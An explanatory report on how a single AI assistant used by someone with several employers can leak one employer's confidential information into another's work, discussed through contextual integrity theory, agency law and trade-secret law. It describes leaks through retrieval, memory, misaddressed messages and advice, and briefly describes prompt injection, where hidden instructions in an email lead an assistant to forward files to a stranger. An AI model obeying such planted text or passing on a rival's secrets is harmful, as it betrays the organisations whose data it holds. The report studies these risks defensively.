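# One AI assistant, several employers: keeping confidential information apart

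## How does one assistant come to hold the secrets of several employers?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that acts for a person by reading files, sending messages and using software tools. People who work for more than one organisation may use a single assistant for all their work. The assistant then holds confidential material from each organisation and can pass some of it to another without being asked. Law firms, banks and the designers of secure computer systems dealt with the same problem, in human staff and ordinary databases, long before language models existed. An assistant makes the problem harder in one respect, because its user cannot see it mixing material from different sources.

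In an invented case, Dana works part-time for three organisations. Alder and Birch both make batteries for electric bikes and compete for the same customers, and Cedar is a bank. Each is a separate work context, meaning one employer or client together with its data, its people and its rules on who may know what. Birch plans to cut its prices in the spring and has told nobody outside the company. Dana knows because the work for Birch requires it. Now Dana asks the assistant to draft Alder's pricing plan. If Alder learned of the cut early, it would gain a good deal, and Birch would lose much of the advantage it hoped for. Cedar competes with neither, but it also has secrets to protect, because a bank learns things about its borrowers that their rivals would like to know.

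### The pricing plan, step by step

The language model inside the assistant is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. Answering a request does not change the model, so it retains nothing from Dana's documents afterwards. Any information it uses about Alder or Birch must be in its context window, the text it works from when producing an answer.

Ordinary software around the model fills that window. Some of the text comes from persistent memory, which stores facts from earlier sessions for use in later ones. More comes through connectors, which let an assistant read or write in an outside service such as email or a file store. Alder, Birch and Cedar each keep their mail and files in a tenant, one organisation's separate account area in a shared cloud service. Alder's staff can't open Birch's files, but Dana has a login to all three tenants and can give the assistant a connector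 to each.

Dana's request then goes through five steps, and Birch's price cut can slip in at most of them.

1. The request arrives. The software puts Dana's sentence into the context window and may add a selection of stored memories. If one of those reads "Birch will cut prices in the spring", the secret is there before any search begins. It is there too if Dana types the request into a conversation that dealt with Birch an hour earlier.
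2. The assistant searches. It turns the request into queries, something like "battery pricing next year", and runs them over the files and mailboxes it can reach. Search software ranks documents by how well they match, and Birch's memo on the price cut matches very well.
3. Text enters the context window. The software copies in the best passages, so that Alder's sales figures may now sit next to Birch's memo.
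4. The model writes. It can state the cut outright, soften it to "expected discounting by a competitor", or merely lean on it when choosing a price for Alder.
5. The result goes out. The draft may appear only on Dana's screen, or the assistant may save it to Alder's shared folder or email it to Alder's head of sales. Once people at Alder can read it, Birch cannot get the secret back.

The assistant may also store a note about the finished plan in its memory. The note will still be there when Dana next works for Birch, which puts Alder's confidential information at risk.

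The mixing at the third step follows from how developers build these systems. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that came to involve people other than their main user. They point out that the standard chat format has a single "user" role for human input, and that developers train the model to respond to one unified conversation. A file name or an email header may show where a passage came from, but the format doesn't require the model to treat Birch's paragraph differently from Alder's.

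### Four routes

The simplest way for the price cut to reach Alder is for the assistant to retrieve it from the wrong source, and recent products have made this easier. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect several Google accounts at once, and on 17 September it extended this to other plugins, its name for connectors. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the change lets users bring their personal and work accounts "into the same conversation" and find emails across all their connected inboxes. This is useful for someone with one job and a private life, but it means that one search by Dana can cover the mail of two competitors. Retrieval does tend to leave a trace. Where the assistant cites the files it used, Dana can follow the citation and see Birch's name on the memo, but may not take the time to look.

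Information remembered from an earlier session is harder to spot. Dana may have no Birch files open and may have disconnected Birch's mailbox weeks ago, but the assistant could still have a stored sentence about the price cut. The more places people use an assistant, the more chances there are for such a sentence to come up. In October, OpenAI began letting people text their always-on agent, called a dot, and the text thread shares memory and plugins with the dot in the app. A remark Dana texts on the way home from Birch could therefore be available to the dot at Alder the next morning.

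An assistant can write a message correctly and still send it to the wrong person. For example, Dana asks for a summary of the price cut for Sam at Birch, and the assistant addresses it to Sam at Alder. Shared documents can also expose information to the wrong people, though more slowly. ChatGPT users can build pages that update themselves from connected apps, and OpenAI warns that anyone who can view a page can see the information added to it, though not the owner's private chats or memory. If Dana shares such a page with colleagues at Alder and leaves Birch's file store among its sources, a Birch figure could appear on it overnight without anyone sending it.

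The last route is advice shaped by what the assistant has read. Alder's plan recommends moving its discount forward to late winter and supports this with Alder's own sales data, never mentioning Birch. A reader at Alder finds nothing odd in it, and Dana may take it for good analysis. This route is much harder to detect than a copied sentence, because someone would have to compare the plan with the one the model would have written without the memo to show that the memo influenced it.

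The routes also combine. A stored memory can shape advice without appearing in it, and a retrieved memo can go to the wrong Sam.

### Why Dana's permissions settle nothing

Companies mostly protect their files with access control, in which software checks whether a given person may read or change a given file. Assistants are generally subject to the same permissions. When OpenAI connected ChatGPT's library to the file stores Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in September, it specified that existing file permissions would continue to apply. Queries through its data plugin also run with the connected account's existing permissions.

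In the case of the pricing plan, that check allows both steps. Dana may read Birch's memo, because Dana's job at Birch depends on it, and Dana may write in Alder's planning folder. Both answers are correct, but the assistant acting for Dana has still moved Birch's secret to Alder. Tighter permissions would not solve this, because Dana could not do Birch's work without the memo.

The harm depends on where the information goes and what it is used for, and the check covers neither. A sentence about the price cut that is harmless in an email to Birch's finance director would be damaging in an email to Alder's. The use can matter even when the recipient is the same. Dana may rightly receive a briefing on the cut while preparing Birch's budget. But if the assistant gives Dana the same briefing during work on Alder's pricing plan, the information is put to a use that Birch never agreed to, even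 though Dana's permissions are the same.

People who hold two jobs have always known both employers' secrets. Dana usually remembers learning of the price cut at Birch, and that memory prompts Dana to keep quiet about it at Alder. The assistant weakens this safeguard. It may draw on a memo that Dana skimmed months ago or never opened and produce a finished paragraph that doesn't show where the information came from, and an always-on agent may do this while Dana is asleep.

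A deeper mismatch is that the assistant is designed to organise information and authority around one primary user, which Chen and colleagues call the "single-user assumption". They mostly consider what happens when a second person becomes involved, such as a family member who shares the assistant or a bystander whose speech it picks up. The assumption fails differently in Dana's case, because Dana is the only user but three organisations have a claim on what the assistant holds, and two of them are rivals. Birch's position resembles that of the people the review calls non-users, who never operate the assistant and become involved because it processes information about them.

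### How common is the situation?

In November 2026, 9.05 million people in the United States held more than one job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected demographic and economic characteristics*. They made up 5.5% of workers, down from 5.8% (9.47 million people) a year earlier. Most of them, 5.2 million, had a part-time job as well as a full-time one. Another 2.2 million had only part-time jobs, as Dana does, and 375,000 had two full-time jobs.

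These rates are not unusual by historical standards. *How Prevalent Is Holding Multiple Jobs in the Postpandemic Labor Market?*, a September 2026 brief by Kyle DeMaria and Urvi Neelakantan for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the rate has recovered from a low of 4.1% in April 2020 and was between 6% and 7% in the mid-1990s. The make-up of the group has changed more than its size. About half of multiple jobholders had a college degree in 2024, compared with roughly 35% in the 1990s. People who run their own incorporated business now have the highest rate. In 2023–25, 8.0% of them held another job, up from 5.6% at the start of the century. This group includes part-time executives and consultants who bill through their own company, though the figures do not count them separately.

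The official count is almost certainly too low, partly because the survey behind it asks only about the past week. Lonnie Golden, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, estimated in Marketplace's *Technology and uncertainty expand ranks of Americans working multiple jobs* (2025) that over 20% of workers had taken on at least one additional job within six months. The Richmond Fed brief reports that administrative records gave a rate of nearly 8% in 2018, about three percentage points above the survey's. The survey also requires at least one job with a wage or salary, so it misses a freelance designer with five clients, no company and no employer. *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives a far looser, unofficial figure of 64 million Americans doing freelance work.

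Most of these people, however, are not in Dana's position. About one in six active job seekers on the recruitment site Indeed already had more than one job at the end of 2025, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that workers with several jobs are heavily concentrated in service-sector and hourly roles. Someone who waits tables at two restaurants seldom has access to confidential information such as a pricing plan. None of these figures shows how many people hold confidential material from competing organisations. Purely as an illustration, if one in fifty of the officially counted multiple jobholders did, that would be about 180,000 people in the United States alone.

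The assistants have spread much faster than the jobs. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times that the company wants to build a personal agent "capable of helping you across everything in your life", including work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Meta got to market first with Muse, which it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Schenck (2026) explains in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse drafts and sends email, among other tasks, and plans each task itself before carrying it out with the user's authorisation. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information. Basic tasks are free, and people can reach Muse through WhatsApp, according to Telecompaper's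 *Meta introduces Muse personal AI assistant*. Muse runs in a private virtual machine, a simulated computer reserved for one user, which may keep Dana's data apart from other people's but does not by itself separate Alder's data from Birch's.

OpenAI introduced dots three weeks later, on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps its context when the user moves from ChatGPT to Slack or Microsoft Teams. Users can set rules that block an action or require their approval for it, and a dot that starts background research on its own has read-only tools. But a dot only has to read Birch's memo to bring it into the context window. At first, the only individual subscribers with access were those on the Pro plans, which start at $100 a month. On 2 December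 OpenAI opened dots to its Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that there is no extra charge and that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager. An agent that can log in as Dana may not need a connector to reach an employer's system. These details show who can get an agent, but not how many people have given one access to two employers' systems.

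### Accident, intent and attack

News of Birch's price cut can reach Alder with different intentions behind it. In an honest accident, Dana wants a good plan for Alder and doesn't want to use any of Birch's information, but the assistant retrieves the memo anyway. Dana and Birch both want that information kept out of the plan, so a clear warning before the draft goes out might be all either of them needs.

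Dana may instead want the assistant to use the secret. Dana might ask outright for a plan that undercuts Birch before the spring, or ask for "the best plan you can make from everything you have" and avoid looking at the sources. A warning does little good, since Dana can dismiss it. Any protection has to hold even against Dana, whose instructions the assistant normally follows.

An outside attacker can also steal confidential information, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the assistant reads and follows them, for instance by forwarding Dana's files to a stranger. People with a single employer face that threat too. Having several employers adds the risk that one employer's information ends up in another's work, either by accident or because the user wants it there, and the rest of this report is mainly about those two cases. They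 can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because the same paragraph about Birch's prices may end up in Alder's plan either way.

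## When is it wrong for information to pass from one job to another?

Dana's assistant has to carry some information between jobs. Alder's staff need to know that Dana can't meet on Tuesday morning, even if the reason is a meeting at Birch. A ban on moving anything between employers would block that harmless message, while Dana's permissions allow the assistant to pass on the price cut. Whether information should pass depends on what it is, where it came from and what people expected when they shared it.

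The best-known answer is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the context it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from public surveillance, such as street cameras and shops' loyalty cards. Little of what these record is secret, yet people object to them, and existing theories of privacy struggled to explain why. Nissenbaum argued that norms about information apply even in public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that this early version of the theory had norms of appropriateness, about what information suits a setting, and norms of distribution, about where it may go next. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking breaks neither kind of norm, but the doctor would break a norm of distribution by telling the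 patient's employer.

Nissenbaum's 2009 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes all such norms using the same five parameters, which appear in extracts published by Internet2, a US university networking consortium. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes it on and the recipient gets it, each in a particular role, such as doctor or client. The information type is the kind of fact involved, and the transmission principle is the condition under which it moves. Confidentiality is the most familiar transmission principle, but there are many others, such as that the recipient needs the information, is entitled to it, has paid for it or owes something similar in return.

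To judge a new practice, Nissenbaum describes it using the five parameters and compares it with the context's entrenched norms, the ones people there already follow. If the practice changes who is involved, what kind of information moves or on what terms, she calls it a prima facie violation, meaning it is wrong unless someone can justify it. A justification has to address harms, freedom, fairness and the balance of power, as well as how the practice affects the purposes of the context itself. For example, doctors owe patients confidentiality but must report certain diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this exception because it supports the values of health care, not as a general trade-off between one patient's interests and other people's.

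### Secrecy, consent and access control

Highly sensitive information can be entirely proper to share, so the theory does not aim to keep information secret. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about a medical condition in confidence. Similarly, Birch's price cut should move freely among the people at Birch who are preparing it.

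Consent is not enough to make a flow proper either. In Nissenbaum's scheme, consent is one transmission principle among many, and it matters whose consent it is. Dana may click "allow" when connecting Birch's mailbox, but the price cut is about Birch, and Dana cannot waive Birch's claim to confidentiality. Nissenbaum (2011) also argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that privacy notices fail because they assume people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Dana is in an even worse position, because nobody connecting a mailbox can predict which of its messages will match a search six months later.

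Access control checks Dana's reading and writing separately, whereas the theory connects them through roles. It treats Dana at Birch and Dana at Alder as different recipients, even though they are the same person. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a document-retrieval system for a fictional clinic, where software refuses a doctor's request if the doctor is acting as an administrator. On this view, news of the price cut has already reached the wrong recipient when the assistant retrieves it for Alder's plan, even if nobody else at Alder sees it.

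### Four flows out of Birch

The table gives the parameters for four things that could pass from Birch to Alder. The last is a finding from Birch's tests that a battery cell Alder buys can overheat.

| | Price cut used in Alder's plan | Spreadsheet method reused at Alder | Meeting clash shown as "busy" | Safety defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Birch | Birch, or nobody in particular | Dana | Birch and the cell's maker |
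| Sender | Dana's assistant, which holds the memo for Birch's work | Dana or the assistant | The assistant, as keeper of Dana's calendar | Dana or the assistant |
| Recipient | Dana at Alder, then Alder's planners | Dana's colleagues at Alder | The colleague arranging a meeting | Alder's engineers |
| Information type | Unannounced pricing decision | Working technique, perhaps with Birch's figures in it | Availability | Safety test result |
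| Transmission principle | In confidence, for Birch's business only | Usually unstated | Colleagues share free times so that they can meet | In confidence, but with lives at risk |
| Judgement | Clearly wrong | Contested | Clearly proper | Contested |

The price cut is the easy case because Birch shared the decision for one purpose and the assistant uses it for another that directly harms Birch. A company that expected its plans to leak this way would stop telling part-time staff about them, and Dana could no longer do the job. That is a reason not to allow the leak, even if customers gain when rivals respond to each other's prices sooner.

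The calendar entry is proper because the assistant changes the information type before sending anything. "Pricing review with Birch's finance director" becomes "busy", which is all a colleague needs to pick another time. If the assistant added the meeting's title, it would be sharing a different type of information, and the entry would no longer be proper.

Whether Dana can rightly reuse the spreadsheet at Alder depends largely on what Dana takes from it. Suppose Dana learned at Birch to forecast sales by separating new customers from returning ones. That technique is hardly about Birch, and people have always carried such skills from job to job. Forbidding this would require them to forget how to do their work. Now suppose the spreadsheet also weights each region by a factor that Birch worked out from years of its own sales. Copying the weights would tell Alder something about Birch's customers,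 so Birch becomes the subject and the information type changes from a technique to a business record. Many cases fall between these two, such as a clever layout that Birch paid a consultant to design, and reasonable people at the two companies would disagree about them.

If a method still works after Dana removes everything learned from Birch's data, it is probably a general skill. This test is useful but imperfect, since a company can also have a valuable secret that contains no data, such as an unusual way of testing cells.

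An assistant also makes the spreadsheet case harder. The norm that people may take skills from one job to another developed around human memory, which keeps the general idea and loses most of the detail. When Dana rebuilds a forecast from memory, she forgets most of Birch's regional weights. An assistant asked to "set up the forecast the way we did it before" may copy the file cell by cell, weights included. Dana's request is innocent and the old norm seems to cover it, but the assistant would be transferring a different type of information.

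Telling Alder about the defect breaks Birch's confidence, so it is a prima facie violation, but silence could leave Alder's customers riding on batteries that may catch fire. Disease reporting is the closest precedent in Nissenbaum's book, and it supports disclosure up to a point. Safe batteries are part of the purpose of the battery business, much as health is the purpose of medicine. But the doctor reports to public health officials and tells them only what they need to know. By analogy, Dana should first press Birch to warn others and then, if Birch refuses, go to a safety regulator. The precedent gives much less support for an assistant putting Birch's test results into a memo for Alder's engineers. The case for disclosure is therefore strong, but who should be told, and when, is open to dispute.

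### Turning norms into rules

Software can apply a norm only if someone writes it down precisely. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a group that included Nissenbaum, did this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before and after what. Their rules cover who the information is about, how it moves, and what the people involved did earlier or must do later. Positive norms state which actions are allowed and negative norms which are not. A negative norm for Dana could look like this:

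always: if send(Dana, Alder, message) and contains(message, Birch, price plan), then earlier: announced(Birch, price plan)

No message from Dana to Alder may contain Birch's price plan unless Birch has already announced it. Unlike an ordinary file permission, this restriction ends automatically when Birch announces the plan.

Some norms instead depend on what happens after the information is shared. A US financial privacy law requires banks to notify customers when they share certain personal information with outside companies, but the slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* point out that the notice may come before or after the sharing.

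Software that inspects the message as it leaves can't determine whether the notice will follow, so it has to let the message through and record that the notice is still due. Barth and colleagues found that their model could express many of the privacy notions in US health, children's and financial law, and that standard procedures could check compliance. The logic cannot determine whether a paragraph about "expected discounting" contains Birch's price plan, or what the norm ought to be.

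Researchers often get norms from surveys in which they vary the parameters of short scenarios, called vignettes, and ask people whether each flow is acceptable. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2016) translated people's expectations into rules that a program can run, written in the logic language Datalog. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), others have used vignettes to study smart-home devices and parents' views of devices for children.

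The results for chatbots do not fit the theory well. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 US users of ChatGPT 30 vignettes each, in which someone shared their conversations with an outside party. Respondents rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100, and the average was 37.6. Sharing without telling them lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered it by two points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by a little over one. Ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, on the purpose of sharing, or on the topic, even when the topic was the respondent's job.

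If recipients didn't matter, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters would be unnecessary. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to any sharing of their chats, or that the vignettes missed the distinctions people care about. Neither explanation helps much with Dana's case, because no vignette had a rival employer as the recipient, and the conversations always belonged to the respondent, whereas the price cut belongs to Birch.

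*CIDER* (2026) comes closer, because its survey participants took the positions of sender, subject and recipient in turn, and also imagined an AI assistant doing the sharing. Birch is in the subject's position. But participants reported what they would feel comfortable with as individuals, and a company's claim to its pricing plans doesn't depend on comfort.

Some systems don't allow for a subject other than the user, such as Birch. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) uses a prompt to split each request into the five parameters, with an instruction to assume that the subject is always the user. A system built on this single-user assumption would treat Birch's memo as information about Dana, for Dana to share.

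Thornton and colleagues had language models write the labels instead, testing six models in seven configurations on 105 invented documents. The models classified a document's sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of permitted recipients for only 23% of documents. Relabelling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions. Sensitivity is probably easier to label because a document usually shows what it is about, while the list of people who may receive it depends on decisions made elsewhere. For example, Birch's memo may never mention that Dana also works for Alder.

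### Does the theory fit employers' secrets?

Nissenbaum built her theory for personal information and social norms, but Birch's price cut is about a company, and Dana's duty to keep quiet about it probably comes from a contract. Nissenbaum (2007) describes the theory as an account of "the transfer of personal information", so a company's secrets fall outside its original scope. This mismatch is serious, but the framework is still usable because a contract fits its five parameters well. A clause such as "for this project only", for example, is a written transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework can be useful outside the theory, as long as nobody then claims to protect privacy as Nissenbaum defines it.

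The moral evaluation is harder to carry over. Birch has a commercial advantage to protect, not dignity or an inner life, and a contract may demand more than any social norm supports. For example, Birch could write a clause claiming every technique Dana learns there. Trade-secret and employment law would determine whether a court enforced the clause, but the clause would not settle whether reusing an ordinary forecasting method is wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make the same point about law in general: photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

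Another difficulty is that two contexts can have opposite norms about the same flow of information. Alder expects its staff to use everything they know for its benefit, while Birch expects its plans to stay confidential. The theory gives priority to the norms of the context where the information was shared, so Alder's expectation reasonably covers only what Dana is free to pass on. This rule settles the case of the price cut, but for the safety defect it only establishes a presumption against sharing, which someone must then overcome.

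It also assumes that there is one recipient, and with an assistant there may be two. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. Participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they thought of the assistant, which doesn't pass judgement on them, or of the company that stores the data. Memory also made what a person said for one task available for all later ones, so the transmission principle changed after the disclosure. The sample is small and the study isn't about battery prices, but Birch faces the same change when a remark made during its budget work becomes a stored memory.

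Entrenched norms can also be bad. If battery makers routinely kept quiet about defects, a test that only compared new flows with old ones would favor continued silence. Nissenbaum concedes that this part of her theory is conservative, and the moral evaluation is meant to correct for this. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that applied the theory to language models and found that none carried out the evaluation. All nine treated laws, users' preferences or some other stand-in as the norm.

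Critics doubt that the evaluation would give consistent answers anyway. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) cites the sociologist James Rule's argument that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. The problem is worst for new technologies, which have no norms of their own yet. The usual remedy is to borrow norms from a similar older setting, as when scholars compared search engines to public libraries. Dana may put all three employers' secrets in the assistant if it is like a private notebook, but if it is like a secretary whom Alder and Birch share, neither company would have agreed to the arrangement. Diamantis expects that in court this freedom to choose a comparison would favour large companies, which have the money and experience to argue for the one that suits them.

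Employers can partly solve this problem for their own secrets by stating their norms in advance, so that nobody has to guess them from an analogy. Thornton and colleagues take this approach in their clinic, where an accountable person or body writes the policy and ordinary software applies it. This works well for the price cut, which Birch can label confidential on the day it makes the decision. It works less well for the spreadsheet, because Birch and Alder can afford lawyers and Dana probably can't. If Birch labels every working method confidential, the software will block Dana's ordinary skills along with the price cut.

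## What does the person owe each employer, and whose instructions should the assistant follow?

A "confidential" stamp on Birch's memo has legal force only if somebody has a duty to respect it. Dana has several such duties. Contracts for this kind of work usually include a confidentiality clause, which forbids her to pass certain information to outsiders or to use it for anything except the employer's business. The clause often continues after the job ends. Dana would break the rule on use if she set Alder's prices with the price cut in mind, even if she told nobody at Alder about it.

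Other duties apply even if the contract doesn't mention them. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. According to Stimmel Law, an American law firm, independent contractors can be agents, and most US courts hold employees to an agent's fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally in the principal's interest. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, an agent may not help the principal's competitors without the principal's consent. Dana therefore needs consent from both Alder and Birch before she can properly hold both jobs. Their consent protects her only if she has told them the facts that matter, which arguably include that one assistant has access to both companies' mail.

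### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also applies to people who never signed anything, including Alder. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU directive of the same year define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken "reasonable" steps to protect it. Birch's price cut can qualify until Birch announces it. Dana's general skill at forecasting is not a trade secret, and the directive expressly lets employees use experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

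Both laws cover use as well as disclosure, and both can apply to someone who didn't steal the secret. The US Act has a rule for secrets acquired by accident or mistake. If Alder learns that its new pricing plan contains Birch's secret before it has materially changed its position, it may not keep using the plan. If it learns this after signing contracts at the new prices, it has a better defence. The EU directive lets member states limit what employees like Dana must pay their employer for revealing a secret unintentionally.

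"Reasonable" steps need not be perfect, but they should fit the risks a company actually faces. Passwords and a confidentiality clause cover some of those risks. If Birch knows that part-time staff connect personal assistants to its mail and does nothing about it, a rival's lawyer can argue that Birch didn't treat its plans as secret. A written policy on assistants is cheap, and it would help Birch in court even if Dana ignored it. (Some US courts go further and restrict a person's new job on the theory of inevitable disclosure, that anyone with such knowledge is bound to use it.)

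### Is telling the assistant already a disclosure?

Even if nothing ever reaches Alder, Dana has let the assistant's provider receive a copy of Birch's memo, and Birch may have no contract with that company. Many confidentiality clauses forbid disclosure to any third party, so she has probably broken hers. It is less clear whether Birch has also lost its trade secret. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. The answer may therefore depend largely on whether the provider's terms of service oblige it to keep the memo confidential.

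Judge Rakoff (2026) considered a similar question in *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to work out his defence after he received a subpoena. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers. When the FBI seized about 31 documents recording these conversations, he claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence.

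Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Heppner was communicating with a third party and because, under Anthropic's privacy policy at the time, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff held that even if some of the information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege when he typed it into Claude, because telling Anthropic was no different from telling any other outsider.

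The ruling is narrower, and so may be less damaging for Birch, than that last point alone suggests. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the view that any use of generative AI in legal matters waives privilege, and describes the decision as applying ordinary principles. Rakoff left open that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's helper if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that business versions with assurances of confidentiality may be treated differently, and pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI. *Warner* was decided only a week earlier, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, so US courts were still some way from a settled rule.

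Privilege also differs from trade-secret protection. Courts construe privilege narrowly because it deprives them of relevant evidence, whereas an owner may share a trade secret with many people as long as it takes reasonable care. Heppner gave away his own protection, but Dana has no right to give away Birch's secret, so Birch should not lose its rights over one unauthorised upload if its precautions were sound. Rakoff's attention to the privacy policy is still relevant, because a court deciding whether the provider owed anyone confidentiality would probably start with the same document. On that reasoning, a consumer account whose terms allow training and onward disclosure is a real risk to Birch's secret, while a business account under a confidentiality contract is much closer to ordinary cloud storage.

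### One agent, several principals

Agency law has long covered people who serve more than one principal, so it is the closest precedent for Dana's assistant. Under its central rule on knowledge, called imputation, the law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. Section 5.03 of the Restatement, which the American Law Institute quotes on its website, applies this rule to any fact material to the agent's duties to that principal.

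*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) illustrates the rule with an art dealer, Bernard, who sells a painting for Isabella as a Vermeer. Bernard knows it is a nineteenth-century forgery, but Isabella doesn't. The buyer can still sue Isabella for fraud, because the law treats her as knowing what Bernard knows. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that the rule is justified partly because agents are tempted to keep quiet about facts their principals would rather not know.

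Section 5.03 has an exception that fits Dana almost exactly. The law does not treat a principal as knowing a fact its agent knows if the agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose it to that principal. For example, what a lawyer learns in confidence from one client doesn't count as another client's knowledge. The Privy Council in London limited the duty to disclose in a similar way in *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), holding that an agent need not tell one principal what is confidential to another. In that case, a Bermuda estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses and had not told one owner that the same buyer had already agreed to buy the other.

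An accidental transfer can harm the company that receives a secret as well as the one that loses it. Suppose an Alder battery containing the cell that Birch's tests found unsafe burns a customer, who argues that Alder knew of the danger because Dana did. Dana's duty of confidence to Birch would normally defeat that argument. But it wouldn't protect Alder if the assistant had already copied Birch's test results into Alder's shared folder, where Alder's own staff could read them.

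Avoiding the facts doesn't help Dana. In agency law, a person has "reason to know" whatever she could reasonably infer from the facts she has. DeMott's example is an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundation, realises that they suggest termites, and looks no further. English judges call this "blind-eye knowledge". The Defend Trade Secrets Act also uses the phrase "reason to know", so Dana takes a considerable risk if she asks the assistant for the best plan it can make "from everything you have" and then doesn't open the sources.

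Two other parts of the doctrine depend on the limits of human memory. US courts have generally treated a principal as knowing what its agent knows, wherever the agent learned it, unless she learned it in confidence, because "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments". An English court, however, refused in 1884 to treat a company as knowing what its secretary had heard when a will was read on the day of a relative's funeral. Courts also don't treat a principal as knowing facts that the agent has forgotten, though some presume that an agent remembers whatever she learned recently. DeMott calls a divided mind an "implausible fiction", but dividing what software stores is an ordinary design choice. A developer can store Alder's and Birch's material separately and can check whether a record still exists.

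The assistant is not legally an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software is not a person and can't agree to anything. An official comment to the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The assistant therefore owes Birch no legal duty, and Birch would have to sue Dana, Alder or perhaps the provider. The law is unclear on whether Dana "knows" the contents of a memo that her assistant has read and she has not. She has no actual knowledge of them, but a court could find that she had reason to know what her tool had presented to her.

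### Three views of the assistant

Perhaps the assistant is an extension of Dana's memory. She already remembers both companies' secrets and may keep them in a notebook, and the law relies on her not to misuse them. On this view, the assistant is a better notebook that serves Dana alone, and her duties to Alder and Birch remain hers. This fits the Restatement's treatment of programs as instruments, and it doesn't require software to judge what a company it has never dealt with would want.

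Heppner's case counts against the comparison. Rakoff decided that the documents were not like private notes that a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. The comparison also fails because an assistant can bring up Birch's prices unprompted while Dana is writing for Alder, which a notebook can't do. The law tolerates mixed memories in people because people can't separate them, but the designer of a database can keep each employer's information separate.

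A second view is that the assistant should act as though it owed each employer separate duties. Estate agents and lawyers already do this for their clients, under rules that let them keep one client's information from another. An assistant built this way would refuse to use Birch's memo for Alder even if Dana asked. It could also protect Birch's information in files Dana had never read, which her own discretion can't protect.

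However, Birch never engaged the assistant. Stimmel Law explains that dual agency in a sale requires the informed consent of both buyer and seller, and Birch may not know that Dana's assistant exists. No one has told the assistant what Birch's rules are either, so it would have to guess them from labels and tone. If it guesses too strictly, Dana can't reuse an ordinary spreadsheet layout, and she can't challenge the refusal in court. "Duty" here can only be shorthand for how developers design the product and what the provider promises in a contract.

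The third option is for each employer to supply its own assistant and forbid the use of any other for its work. Birch would then choose the provider, sign a confidentiality contract with it, set the rules and keep the records, all of which would count towards reasonable measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that an organisation can control a system of several AI agents on its own authority only if it governs every agent in it. When several organisations share an environment, each depends on rules it has to agree with the others. The report is about AI agents that deal with one another, not a worker with three jobs, but it describes much the same loss of control as Birch's.

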